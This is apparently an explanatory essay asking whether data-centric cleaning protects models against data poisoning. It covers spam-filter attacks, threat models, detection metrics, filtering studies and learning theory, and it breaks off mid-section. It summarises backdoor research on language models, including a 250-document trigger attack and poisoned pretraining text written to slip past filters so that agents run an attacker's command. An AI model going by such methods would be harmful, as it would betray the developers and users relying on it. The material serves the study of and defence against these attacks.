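# Data-Centric AI and Data Poisoning: Does Better Data Protect a Model Against Attack?

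## Training data and how it can be poisoned

In machine learning, developers build software by fitting a model to examples, called training data, instead of writing its rules by hand. Data-centric AI is a research programme that seeks better AI systems by systematically improving the training data while keeping the model largely fixed. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data to make the trained model misbehave. Because both change the training data, a developer who cleans a dataset to make a model more accurate might reasonably hope to remove poison too.

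Researchers have studied poisoning for about twenty years. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008 and are still the easiest example.

### How a model depends on its examples

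To build a spam filter, a developer collects emails and labels each one "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail). These labelled emails are the training set. The model uses certain properties of each email, called features, such as which words it contains. Training turns the labelled examples into a model that assigns labels to new emails. The developer also holds back a separate set of labelled emails, the test set, and measures how often the model labels them correctly.

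SpamBayes, the free filter that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked in 2008, is trained by counting. Each word w gets a score:

score(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

Here s(w) and h(w) are the shares of training spam and training ham that contain the word. In a made-up training set of 480 spam and 500 ham emails, the word "tender" (a bid for a contract) appears in 4 spam and 20 ham. The shares are 0.83% and 4%, so the score is 0.17, and the word counts as evidence of legitimate mail. SpamBayes then moves the scores of rare words toward a neutral value, combines the scores of the words that give the strongest evidence, and sorts the message into ham, spam or "unsure".

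Adding 20 spam emails that all contain "tender" means the word appears in 24 of 500 spam emails, or 4.8%, and raises its score to 0.55. The word was a sign of legitimate mail and is now weak evidence of spam, although nobody changed the software and every label is correct.

Most modern models, including neural networks, depend on their examples in a less visible way. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. With one common loss, a model that gives a spam-labelled email a 90% probability of being spam has a loss of −ln(0.9), about 0.11, on that email. At a 10% probability, the loss is −ln(0.1), about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, in many small steps that lower the average loss. A wrong label therefore changes the parameters just as a right one does, and often more, because the loss on it starts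 high. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which neural networks fitted completely random labels with zero training error, then failed on test data.

During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns mostly without human labels. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text, and the token that actually comes next serves as the label, so anyone whose text ends up in the training set has in effect written labels too.

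### Ordinary error and data poisoning

An ordinary error is a flaw in the data that nobody intended, such as a wrong label, a duplicate or garbled text. Such errors are common even in standard datasets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten well-known test sets, based on suspicious labels that an algorithm picked out and people then checked.

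In data poisoning, an attacker supplies training examples chosen for their effect on the model, and the victim trains on them in the usual way. This intent distinguishes poisoned data from ordinary errors. In an evasion attack, the attacker instead crafts an input that an already trained model gets wrong. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers directly with the parameters or the training procedure.

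Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, but they list three incidents, all involving systems that kept updating on data outsiders sent them. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others caused VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to misclassify a ransomware family by submitting near-copies of it.

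AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) described a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to feeding false information to AI companies' data collectors. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries usually draw on live web pages, though, so that episode may not have involved training data.

### What attackers want

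An indiscriminate attack aims to lower a model's overall accuracy. Nelson and colleagues used one, which they called a dictionary attack, against the spam filter SpamBayes. They sent it spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. Once the filter had trained on these emails, it treated ordinary words as evidence of spam, and legitimate mail stopped reaching the inbox. About 100 such emails in a training set of 10,000 were enough to make the filter useless to most people.

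A targeted attack aims to change a model's output on chosen inputs and leave its other outputs unchanged. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the rival's name and products. The researchers tested this on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, with 300 attack emails and a clean inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target email, the spam filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets.

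A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. In a spam filter, an attacker could have training emails that contain a certain odd word labelled "ham", and later put that word into real spam. Researchers more often test backdoors on image classifiers. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) used the classic method of stamping a 3-by-3-pixel white square into the corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and relabelling those images as one fixed class. Triggers can be much less conspicuous. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists imperceptible image patterns and, for text, particular tokens, whole sentences and writing styles.

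To use a backdoor, an attacker must tamper with the training data and later supply an input containing the trigger that activates it. But a backdoor is hard to notice because the model can score normally on any test set that lacks the trigger, whereas an indiscriminate attack shows up as soon as someone measures accuracy.

### What attackers can alter

Some attackers control only the labels. For example, a spammer with many email accounts could mark advertisements as "not spam" without changing their text. Researchers call this label flipping. Other attackers control only the features. The contractor, for example, writes the text of the attack emails, but the customer or the mail system labels them. An attacker who controls both labels and features can plant an email with a trigger word and a false label, as in the white-square recipe.

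*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) combines these cases in one formula. The attacker may modify up to n training examples, changing the features of each by at most ε and the label by at most ν. Setting ε = 0 gives label flipping, and setting ν = 0 limits the attack to features. A stronger attacker may replace examples with any data.

Clean-label poison consists of poisoned examples whose labels look correct to a human reviewer. The contractor's emails are an example, since they are spam and are labeled "spam". *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack on networks that process streams of timed events, and explains why inspecting or redoing the labels finds nothing to correct. The attack alters only examples that already belong to the class the attacker wants the model to output, and it leaves their labels unchanged. According to Vassilev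 and colleagues, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors that also change labels.

Poison that changes an example's features but not its label is clean-label only if the label is still correct after the change. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) points out that inserting the single word "no" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. It proposes measuring whether poison is clean-label by asking if a person would give the altered example the same label.

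### Threat models

A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, a description of the attacker's aim and knowledge, what the attacker can change, and how much of it.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the training data, the model and its settings, to black-box, where they know almost nothing about any of these. Grey-box covers everything in between. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) explain in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* that white-box attacks are not always realistic but represent the worst case for a defender. Less informed attackers can train a stand-in model on similar data, design poison against it and rely on the poison working against the real model too. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the poison to pass it.

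The second part, what the attacker can change, covers features and labels as well as more specific limits. Nelson and colleagues assumed that their attacker could write any email body but no headers, and that every attack email would be used in training as spam.

A full threat model also describes the defender. In *SCR* (2026), a method for detecting backdoor poison in images, the attacker is a contributor who can alter some of the contributed images and their labels but does not control training. The defender sees the whole dataset and controls training, but does not know whether the data is poisoned, how much of it is poisoned, what type of poison was used, or which trigger and class the attacker chose. The defender also has a small set of labelled images known to be clean, which may be the hardest assumption to meet outside a laboratory.

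The amount of data an attacker can change is expressed as either a poison count (the number of poisoned examples) or a poison rate (their share of the training set). The choice matters a great deal for large models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training text included poisoned documents in which ordinary text was followed by a trigger and then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A threat model with a fixed poison rate, say 0.1%,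 would have missed this result because it assumes that poisoning a larger model takes proportionally more text.

Poisoning rates also depend on whether the unit is messages or tokens. The dictionary emails were so long that when they made up 2% of the messages, they contained about seven times as many tokens as all the original mail.

### Measuring attacks and defences

The made-up training set above now has 1,000 emails, 20 of them poisoned. Suppose the attacker wants bids to land in the spam folder, and the developer tests the trained model on 40 legitimate bids. The model sends 34 of them to spam. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted, here 85%. To interpret that figure, the developer also needs to know how many of the 40 bids a model trained on clean data would have sent to spam and how accurate the poisoned model remains on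 ordinary mail.

Suppose also that, before training the spam filter, the developer had run a data filter, a program that flags suspicious training examples for removal. The data filter flags 50 emails, of which 15 are poison and 35 are innocent.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poison count | Poisoned training examples | 20 |
| Poison rate | Poisoned examples ÷ all training examples | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% |
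| Attack success rate | Test cases that go the attacker's way ÷ test cases the attacker aimed at | 34 ÷ 40 = 85% |
| Recall | Flagged poison ÷ all poison | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% |
| Precision | Flagged poison ÷ everything flagged | 15 ÷ 50 = 30% |
| False positive rate | Flagged clean examples ÷ all clean examples | 35 ÷ 980 = 3.6% |

A spam filter's precision is the share of messages it marks as spam that really are spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an early experiment in which researchers added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. Precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

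When poison is rare, a filter can have a low false positive rate and still have very poor precision. If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, a filter that flags only 0.1% of clean documents still flags about a million of them. Even if it also catches every poisoned document, only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. A developer may be willing to discard a million documents, but nobody is going to read them all to find the attack.

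High recall can also be misleading, because the harm depends on how many poisoned documents remain. If 100 poisoned documents are harmless, as they were for Souly and colleagues, a recall of 60% is enough to stop an attacker who plants 250, since 100 remain. If the attacker plants 2,500, recall must reach 96% to leave the same number.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains small spam filters with and without a given email, compares their errors on 50 other messages, and discards the email if it does clear damage. It caught every dictionary attack email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the contractor's emails because they affect a bid that has not arrived yet, and the 50 messages may show no trace of the damage. The check would have suited honest mistakes that made the filter worse across the board, as the dictionary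 emails did to an extreme degree. In this experiment, whether a method suited to removing mistakes also removed attacks depended on the attacker's aim.

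## What data-centric AI claims and how the claims have fared

### Where the programme came from

Developers cleaned training data long before the term "data-centric AI" existed. Andrew Ng, the founder of the Google Brain research lab, popularized the term. He began campaigning for the idea around March 24, 2021, according to Scale AI's transcript of a later talk. In *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, Ng (2021) described an AI system as code plus data. Researchers had spent decades improving the code while leaving the benchmark datasets unchanged. Ng argued that for many practical applications, especially those with fewer than 10,000 examples, teams would make faster progress by improving the data.

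Much of the argument concerns consistent labels. MIT Sloan's *Why it’s time for 'data-centric artificial intelligence'* gives Ng's example of a pill factory, where two well-trained inspectors may disagree about whether a pill is "chipped" or "scratched". Such disagreements partly cancel out in a very large dataset. A factory that has made only 50 defective phones has too few pictures to rely on this, but its inspectors can agree on a rule and relabel all 50.

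Ng then held a competition that reversed the usual rules by fixing the model and letting entrants change the data. They started with 1,500 images of handwritten Roman numerals and could alter the dataset freely, up to 10,000 images, as one winning team explains in *How We Won the First Data-Centric AI Competition*. Ng (2021) reports 2,458 datasets from 489 individuals and teams in *Congrats to the Data-Centric Competition Winners!* The baseline score was 64.4%, and the best entry reached 86.4%.

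The same year, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google (2021) described what happens when nobody does this work. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, they interviewed 53 people who were building AI for health, farming, conservation and similar fields in India, Africa and the United States. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", a data problem whose effects compound and surface much later. One team built a model to predict where poachers would strike, and learned after patrollers disputed its predictions that most past poaching attacks were missing from the data. The researchers found interviewees partly through personal contacts and relied on the interviewees' own accounts, so the 92% shows that practitioners know the problem well but doesn't measure how often projects fail.

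### Definitions and tasks

*Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) defines the field as a framework to develop, iterate and maintain data for AI systems. *The Principles of Data-Centric AI* (Jarrahi, Memariani and Guha, 2022) emphasizes repeating a cycle in which a team trains a model, looks for errors that come from the data, changes the data, checks whether its quality has improved, and trains again.

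Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2022) write in *Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence* that the data-centric approach differs from ordinary practice mainly because developers generally hold the model fixed and judge a change to the data by whether the model then performs better. This is a sensible way to find ordinary errors, but it can miss a backdoor, which need not lower the test score.

The table lists the main tasks, with examples from Zha and colleagues and from another survey, *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021).

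| Task | What developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Find, buy or generate examples | Produce driving scenes with a simulator |
| Labelling | Attach the answers the model should learn | Write many small programs that each guess a label, and combine the guesses |
| Cleaning | Correct or remove faulty examples | Fill in missing values and drop duplicates |
| Selecting | Choose which examples or features to train on | Keep a smaller subset with the same overall make-up |
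| Valuing | Score each example's contribution to the model's performance | Decide which data is worth keeping up to date |
| Maintaining | Keep checking data as it arrives | Compare each new batch's statistics with those of earlier batches |

Zha and colleagues also include the data that people feed to a finished model, such as test sets and prompts, which makes the field very broad. Advocates often praise it as a whole, but they are making three separate claims: that better data makes models more accurate, that improving data is cheaper than improving models, and that better data makes systems more robust.

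### Accuracy

There are many labeling errors to fix. An estimated 3.3% of labels are wrong in ten well-known test sets, and Whang and colleagues report higher rates, from 8% to 38%, for several real-world datasets. In one collection of animal photos, for example, annotators mistook cheetahs for jaguars. Errors in test sets also make it harder to measure progress accurately. If 3.3% of the labels are wrong, a model that gets every answer right scores only 96.7%.

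In their survey, Whang and colleagues describe an experiment on training sets of differing label quality. When the labels were poor, accuracy stopped rising however many examples the researchers added, and only better labels could raise it further. The survey also covers CleanML, a project that tested whether standard cleaning methods improved the models trained afterwards. Often they did not, and sometimes they made the models worse. No single method was best, and the harm disappeared when developers chose a suitable model. Many of these methods came from database management, where the aim is to make records obey rules, but a record can break a rule without making a model less accurate. Whang and colleagues therefore recommend cleaning data specifically to improve the model's accuracy.

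For language models, the main evidence comes from filtering web text. Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and throw most of it away. DCLM-Baseline, a well-known filtered dataset, keeps about 2% of the text. Even the leading critics of filtering, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), found that it helps when computing power is scarce. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, models trained on raw Common Crawl text with the smallest computing budgets did worse than models trained on any of five filtered versions, including DCLM-Baseline.

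Gains also appear in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a pretrained model. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compared a broadly filtered set of 1.83 million examples with a strictly filtered set of 1.15 million. The smaller set gave a higher average score on six benchmarks (68.83 against 67.98), although scores fell on two of them. In *MetaCurate* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model solved 74.3% of a set of coding tasks after training on selected examples and 72.7% after training on random ones. Both gains are far smaller than the 22 points in Ng's competition.

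### Cost

Ng's favourite evidence that data work takes little time comes from a steel plant that used AI to find defects in steel sheets. In a talk that Scale AI transcribed, Ng said that an engineer took about two weeks to raise performance to over 90% by improving the data. The story is plausible, but it is one case from someone whose company, Landing AI, sells this approach. The competition doesn't settle the matter either, because entrants weren't allowed to change the model and we don't know what the same effort would have achieved if spent on it.

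Whang and colleagues cite estimates that preparing data already takes between 45% and 90% of the time in a machine-learning project. Ng argues that if data preparation is 80% of the work, teams should treat it as their most important work and build better tools for it.

"Improving the data" can mean correcting examples or discarding them. Correcting examples takes labour, while discarding them shrinks the dataset, which hurts most when it is already small. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the effects of dataset size and selection using records of AI agents fixing software. Doubling the training set from 500 to 1,000 records lowered the loss by about 12.7%. Picking the best records instead of random ones lowered it by less than 1%, which could be chance. With 2,000 records, the benefit of picking rose to 3.6%. Careful selection seems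 to help once there are enough records to choose from, which may be why it worked for ZGCM-1, with more than a million examples. Ng's case for small datasets is therefore stronger for fixing labels than for discarding examples, which Ng also recommends in the slides of *The Data Centric AI Approach*: "Toss out bad examples. More data is not always better!"

### Robustness and poisoning

Sambasivan and colleagues promise that better data practices will produce "safer and more robust systems", meaning systems that keep working when conditions change. The most common type of cascade, which 54.7% of interviewees reported, arose when models were used in the messy conditions of the physical world, and one trigger was training data that was too clean. Some models for detecting eye disease, trained on spotless images, failed when images had small specks of dust on them. A few teams added noisy images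 to their training data to prevent such failures. Jarrahi and colleagues also warn that removing all outliers and noise may leave data that no longer represents the real world.

None of this concerns an attacker. Dust lands by accident, so a developer who has seen enough dusty images can prepare for the next one.

Advocates of data-centric AI have written much less about poisoning. In a short companion to their survey, *Data-centric AI* (2023), Zha and colleagues list five open challenges for the field, including biased data and a lack of benchmarks, but not poisoning. Whang and colleagues do discuss poisoning, and describe data sanitization, the removal of poison before training, as "an extreme version of data cleaning". Its main method is to discard outliers, but they note that attackers design poison to be hard to detect. They cite a study that built new attacks to test existing defences,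 and report its conclusion that no technique adequately defends against carefully designed attacks.

Elsewhere, though, their survey doesn't clearly separate attacks from accidents. Its table of "types of data poisoning" lists noisy features, missing features, noisy labels and missing labels. Under missing features, it discusses gaps in hospital records and broken sensors. For attackers who flip labels at random, it recommends methods developed for honest labelling mistakes. One of these, Co-teaching, trains at each step only on the examples with the lowest loss, on the assumption that a high loss indicates a wrong label. The developer must also specify what share of the labels is wrong. They may be able to estimate this for annotators' mistakes, but are unlikely to know it when an attacker has changed the labels.

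The survey's stated focus is poisoning, but its advice on noisy features includes defences against evasion attacks, such as feature squeezing. Feature squeezing simplifies an input (for example by reducing the number of colours in an image) and checks whether the model's output changes, but it does not clean a training set.

### A challenge to filtering

Until recently, most critics of data-centric AI argued about how much to filter. Leo Gao reported in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) that aggressive filtering can make a language model worse at many tasks. Gao suggested that a filter's quality score only approximates what developers want, so filtering too aggressively for a high score does damage. Mohri and colleagues went further and asked whether developers with enough computing power should filter web text at all.

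Their question was how good a model one can get out of a dataset if cost is no object. In symbols, they looked for

L*(D) = the minimum of loss(D, M, N) over all M and N

where D is the dataset, M is the number of parameters in the model and N is the number of training steps. Training on all of Common Crawl was far beyond their budget, so they shrank the problem. They drew a random pool of about 670 million tokens from pages collected before 2023 and applied five filters to it.

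| Training set | What the filter keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | Everything | 100% |
| Stop-word filter | Documents with at least two common English words such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| Repetition filter | Documents without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English filter | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all three filters above and several similar ones | 13% |
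| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents that survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each set for varying lengths of time, often making many full passes, called epochs, over the same text. They then measured the loss on three other collections of text: a cleaned web dataset, a set of educational web pages and a set of machine-written texts. If anything, these tests should have favoured the filtered sets, because the test text is also relatively tidy.

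Filtering helped the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters. When trained on the raw pool, it looked unlikely ever to catch up with versions trained on the four looser filtered sets, even after 100 billion tokens of training. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the raw pool eventually beat those trained on any of the five filtered sets, and larger models did so sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from the 1-billion-parameter model trained on raw text. DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because it kept only 2.1% of the pool, or about 14 million tokens. The researchers therefore gave it 100 million tokens in a separate test, but the raw pool still produced the better model.

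Next they deliberately added junk, either random strings of letters arranged like words or extra web pages with their words shuffled. Both hurt small models, and the damage shrank as models grew. After about 11 billion tokens of training, the 330-million-parameter model even did better with most amounts of shuffled text than without any. Only the largest amount, eight times the size of the original pool, had not yet helped when training stopped. The researchers attribute this benefit to the information that shuffled text still contains. If someone scrambles "The capital of France is Paris", the words "France" and "Paris" still appear together.

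The full archive is far larger than 670 million tokens, so the result might not hold for it. The researchers compared raw text with RefinedWeb on pools of up to 10 billion tokens, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. For a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook RefinedWeb after about one epoch on the smallest pool, three epochs on a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten on the largest. The largest pool was 15 times the size of the smallest and needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer epochs, while for an 80-million-parameter model, raw text never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest pool.

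From these measurements they extrapolated to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, all of Common Crawl before 2023. They estimated computing power with a standard rule of six arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per parameter per training token. One version assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, and the other assumed four epochs. Both put the crossover near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for today's largest training runs. At 600 tokens per parameter, that means a model with about 17 trillion parameters and some 40 passes through the pool. The curves fit the measured points very well, but the largest pool measured was 24,000 times smaller than the one they were extended to.

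Other work from 2026 suggests that the best policy may lie between strict filtering and none. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) also found that training once on all the unfiltered text beat repeating a strictly filtered set, but it predicts that a moderate filter would beat both. The paper found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated data than dense models, which use all of them. Mohri and colleagues tested only dense models. For models that match images with text, *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) found that filtered data alone was best for short training, and a mix of filtered data and the full dataset was best overall.

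Duplicates are another uncertainty, because a small random sample of the web contains fewer copies of the same page than the whole web does. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) found that repeating part of the training data can waste computing power in small models. Mohri and colleagues do not expect duplicates to change their general conclusion, but their experiments were unlikely to detect such a problem.

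The challenge therefore seriously weakens one claim of data-centric AI, that low-quality text is harmful in itself and developers should always discard it. Ng's original argument is mostly unaffected, since a factory with 50 labelled photos of defects is in a very different position from a company with more computing power than text. Filtering also keeps a practical advantage, because 10³⁰ operations are out of reach for now and filtered text produces better models when computing power is limited.

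### False text and planted text

Mohri and colleagues think there are limits to what large models can tolerate, and they distinguish strange text from wrong text. A page of shuffled words is strange, but it does not teach a model a false answer to an ordinary question. A model trained often enough on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" should learn the wrong capital. They concede that someone could construct harmful data, such as false content that looks identical to high-quality text, but they did not find much of it in Common Crawl.

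Their evidence for this is a small check. They took questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models, searched Common Crawl for documents with matching keywords, and had another model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most documents did neither. In astronomy they found an average of 2.03 supporting documents per question and 0.14 contradicting ones. The figures were 2.80 and 0.23 in medical genetics, and 5.89 and zero in world religions. These results are reassuring about the mistakes people normally make on the web, but they offer little evidence about attacks, because an attacker can pick a question that few pages answer and write false pages about it.

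The paper also includes a formula for when filtering helps a model answer a question. Let p be the share of relevant training text that gives the right answer. Let r be the share of this correct text that the filter keeps, and w the share of the wrong text that it keeps. In a simplified model where predictions follow the most similar training examples, the improvement from filtering is

−log(p + (1 − p) × w/r)

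This is positive only if w is smaller than r, that is, if the filter removes a larger share of the wrong text than of the correct text. Suppose 90% of the text about France's capital is correct. A filter that keeps half of the correct text and a tenth of the wrong text raises the correct share to about 98%. But if the wrong 10% consists of pages an attacker wrote in the polished style that the filter selects for, the filter might keep all of them and still only half of the correct text. The correct share would then fall to about 82%, lower than with no filter.

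Some developers have begun to filter for truth as well as style. The data pipeline for *InfiX-V1* (2026), a language model, runs a misinformation classifier on websites that have already passed its quality checks. This addresses the right weakness, at least for claims that the classifier can recognise as false.

A backdoor does not require false claims in the training data. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues contained gibberish, much like the random strings that Mohri and colleagues found nearly harmless. But Souly and colleagues put a trigger before the gibberish, and the two studies used different tests. Mohri and colleagues measured average loss on ordinary text, where a trigger almost never appears.

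The tolerance for junk may come from the same ability that makes backdoors possible. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process bad text in components that barely interact with those it uses for good text. They illustrate this with a simple linear model that, given enough capacity, learns several tasks without interference when each task's inputs are clearly distinguishable. One of their experiments fits this explanation. Training on shuffled pages improved predictions across whole documents, but the advantage disappeared for the first word, where the model has no earlier text to show whether the page is shuffled. A trigger provides the same kind of cue, so a model with the capacity to learn junk separately also has the capacity to learn to produce gibberish after a particular phrase without getting worse at anything else.

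## Why deliberate poison is harder than ordinary error

In the 1980s, researchers in computational learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, worked out how many wrong examples an algorithm can tolerate. It can still learn when almost half the labels are wrong at random, but a few percent of wrong examples can be too many if an adversary chooses them.

### Random label noise

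Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagined a customs official learning to recognise smugglers. The official searches every traveller for a while, then settles on a rule. Sometimes a search misses a smuggler's stash, or finds contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's bag. In this model, each search gives the wrong label with the same probability η, independently of the others, and η is below one half because at one half the labels would be no better than coin flips.

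Suppose the official has N candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The correct rule disagrees only with wrong labels, so its disagreement rate is η. A rule that misjudges a share d of travellers disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. Its expected disagreement rate is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

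Because η is below one half, the extra term is positive, and every bad rule disagrees with more labels than the correct one. A rule with error e or more falls behind by at least e(1 − 2η). Noise narrows this gap without closing it, and a large enough sample will reveal any gap. To end up with an error below e, with probability at least 1 − δ, this many examples are enough:

m = 2 / (e²(1 − 2η)²) × ln(2N/δ)

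The table shows the result for 1,000 candidate rules, a target error of 5% and 95% confidence.

| Wrong labels | Disagreement of the correct rule | Disagreement of a rule with 5% error | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 14% | about 13,000 |
| 20% | 20% | 23% | about 24,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 41% | about 212,000 |
| 45% | 45% | 45.5% | about 848,000 |

With perfect labels, about 200 examples would be enough. Random noise therefore means that a developer needs many more examples, but with enough of them the developer can overcome it. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is also sometimes impractically slow. Angluin and Laird gave a fast method for one important class of logical formulas.

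The theorem covers the easiest kind of ordinary error, and errors in real datasets are often harder to correct. For example, annotators who mistake cheetahs for jaguars keep making the same mistake on one kind of picture, so collecting more pictures from them will not correct it.

### Malicious noise

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li replaced random errors with ones chosen by an adversary. The adversary supplies each example with probability β and can choose anything. It has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of genuine examples and the current state of the learning algorithm. They proved that, for all but trivial sets of rules, no algorithm can reliably get its error below e once β reaches e/(1 + e), however much data or computing power it has. For e = 0.05, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

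The proof constructs two possible worlds that produce the same training data. In a spam-filter version, 5% of spam in the first world mentions refunds and 5% of legitimate mail mentions tenders. In the second world, the topics are swapped. All other mail is easy to classify and is the same in both worlds. The developer collects 2,100 emails labelled "spam", of which the attacker has supplied 100 (4.8%).

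| Emails labelled "spam" | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| 100 that mention refunds | Genuine | Planted |
| 100 that mention tenders | Planted | Genuine |
| 1,900 others | Genuine | Genuine |

The attacker makes the reverse change to the emails labelled "ham". The developer then has the same two piles of mail in either world and cannot tell which topic is really spam. No matter how the filter treats refunds and tenders, it misjudges 5% of the spam or 5% of the legitimate mail in at least one of the worlds. With ten times as much data, there would be 1,000 emails on each topic, but there would still be a tie. Random noise cannot produce such a tie, because it leaves most of the labels on every topic correct.

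This is a worst case, in which the rare topics happen to suit the attacker. Real datasets may tolerate more. Kearns and Li also proved that, with a finite set of rules and enough data, picking the rule with the fewest disagreements with the data still works if β is below e/4. For a target error of 5%, the highest malicious rate that any algorithm can always tolerate therefore lies between 1.25% and about 4.8%. A recent theory paper, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), notes that many efficient algorithms can reach arbitrarily high accuracy despite random noise, whereas in several adversarial models the error essentially cannot fall below the noise rate.

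Random noise loses its advantage over deliberate poison when the developer collects only one kind of example, such as spam, and knows only an upper bound on the noise rate. Kearns and Li's limit of e/(1 + e) then applies to random mislabelling as well.

### How poison differs from error

Poisoned examples are coordinated. If 100 random mistakes were spread over the 2,000 genuine spam emails, only about five would fall on the 100 that mention refunds, but the attacker puts all 100 planted emails on a single topic. Random mistakes pull a model in many directions and partly cancel out, while poisoned examples all pull the same way. This makes poison more dangerous, but it also gives a defender a pattern to look for that scattered mistakes lack. *TraceGuard* (2026), a method for filtering poison out of multimodal data, relies on that pattern. Poison succeeds only if it produces a strong enough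 net change in what the model learns, so an attacker who suppresses the shared effect also weakens the attack.

Attackers also choose poison for its effect. Most honest mistakes occur in common kinds of input, where many correct examples outweigh them. An attacker can instead pick a topic with few genuine examples, such as one rival's bid. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can even invent a trigger that appears in no genuine document, so no clean example contradicts what the model learns about it from the poison.

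Finally, attackers can design poison to evade a defence, whereas annotators' mistakes do not become subtler when a developer installs a new filter. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of writing poison. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run the attacker's command whenever the trigger appeared.

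One kind of poison imitated chat transcripts, with conspicuous formatting that a filter could search for. The other stated the rule in ordinary technical prose. The researchers counted the attack as a success on a test prompt if it worked at least once in the agent's 32 tries. When the trigger was a kind of file path that occurs naturally on the target's computers, the less conspicuous prose succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 3.2% for the transcripts. But the researchers added both kinds to a dataset that was already filtered, so the experiment doesn't show how much of either a web filter would have removed.

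### Does clean data dilute poison?

In Kearns and Li's theory, error depends on the share of bad examples, so a developer can dilute poison by adding clean data. If an attacker can plant only 100 emails and the developer expands the dataset from 2,100 emails to 21,000, the malicious share drops below 0.5%. But the theory covers only error on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor need not cause, so a model could meet the theorem's accuracy target and still respond to a trigger.

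Souly and colleagues tested dilution in their pretraining experiments by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew. They trained most of the models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. For the two smallest of the four model sizes, they also tried half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered the poisoned documents at random through each training set.

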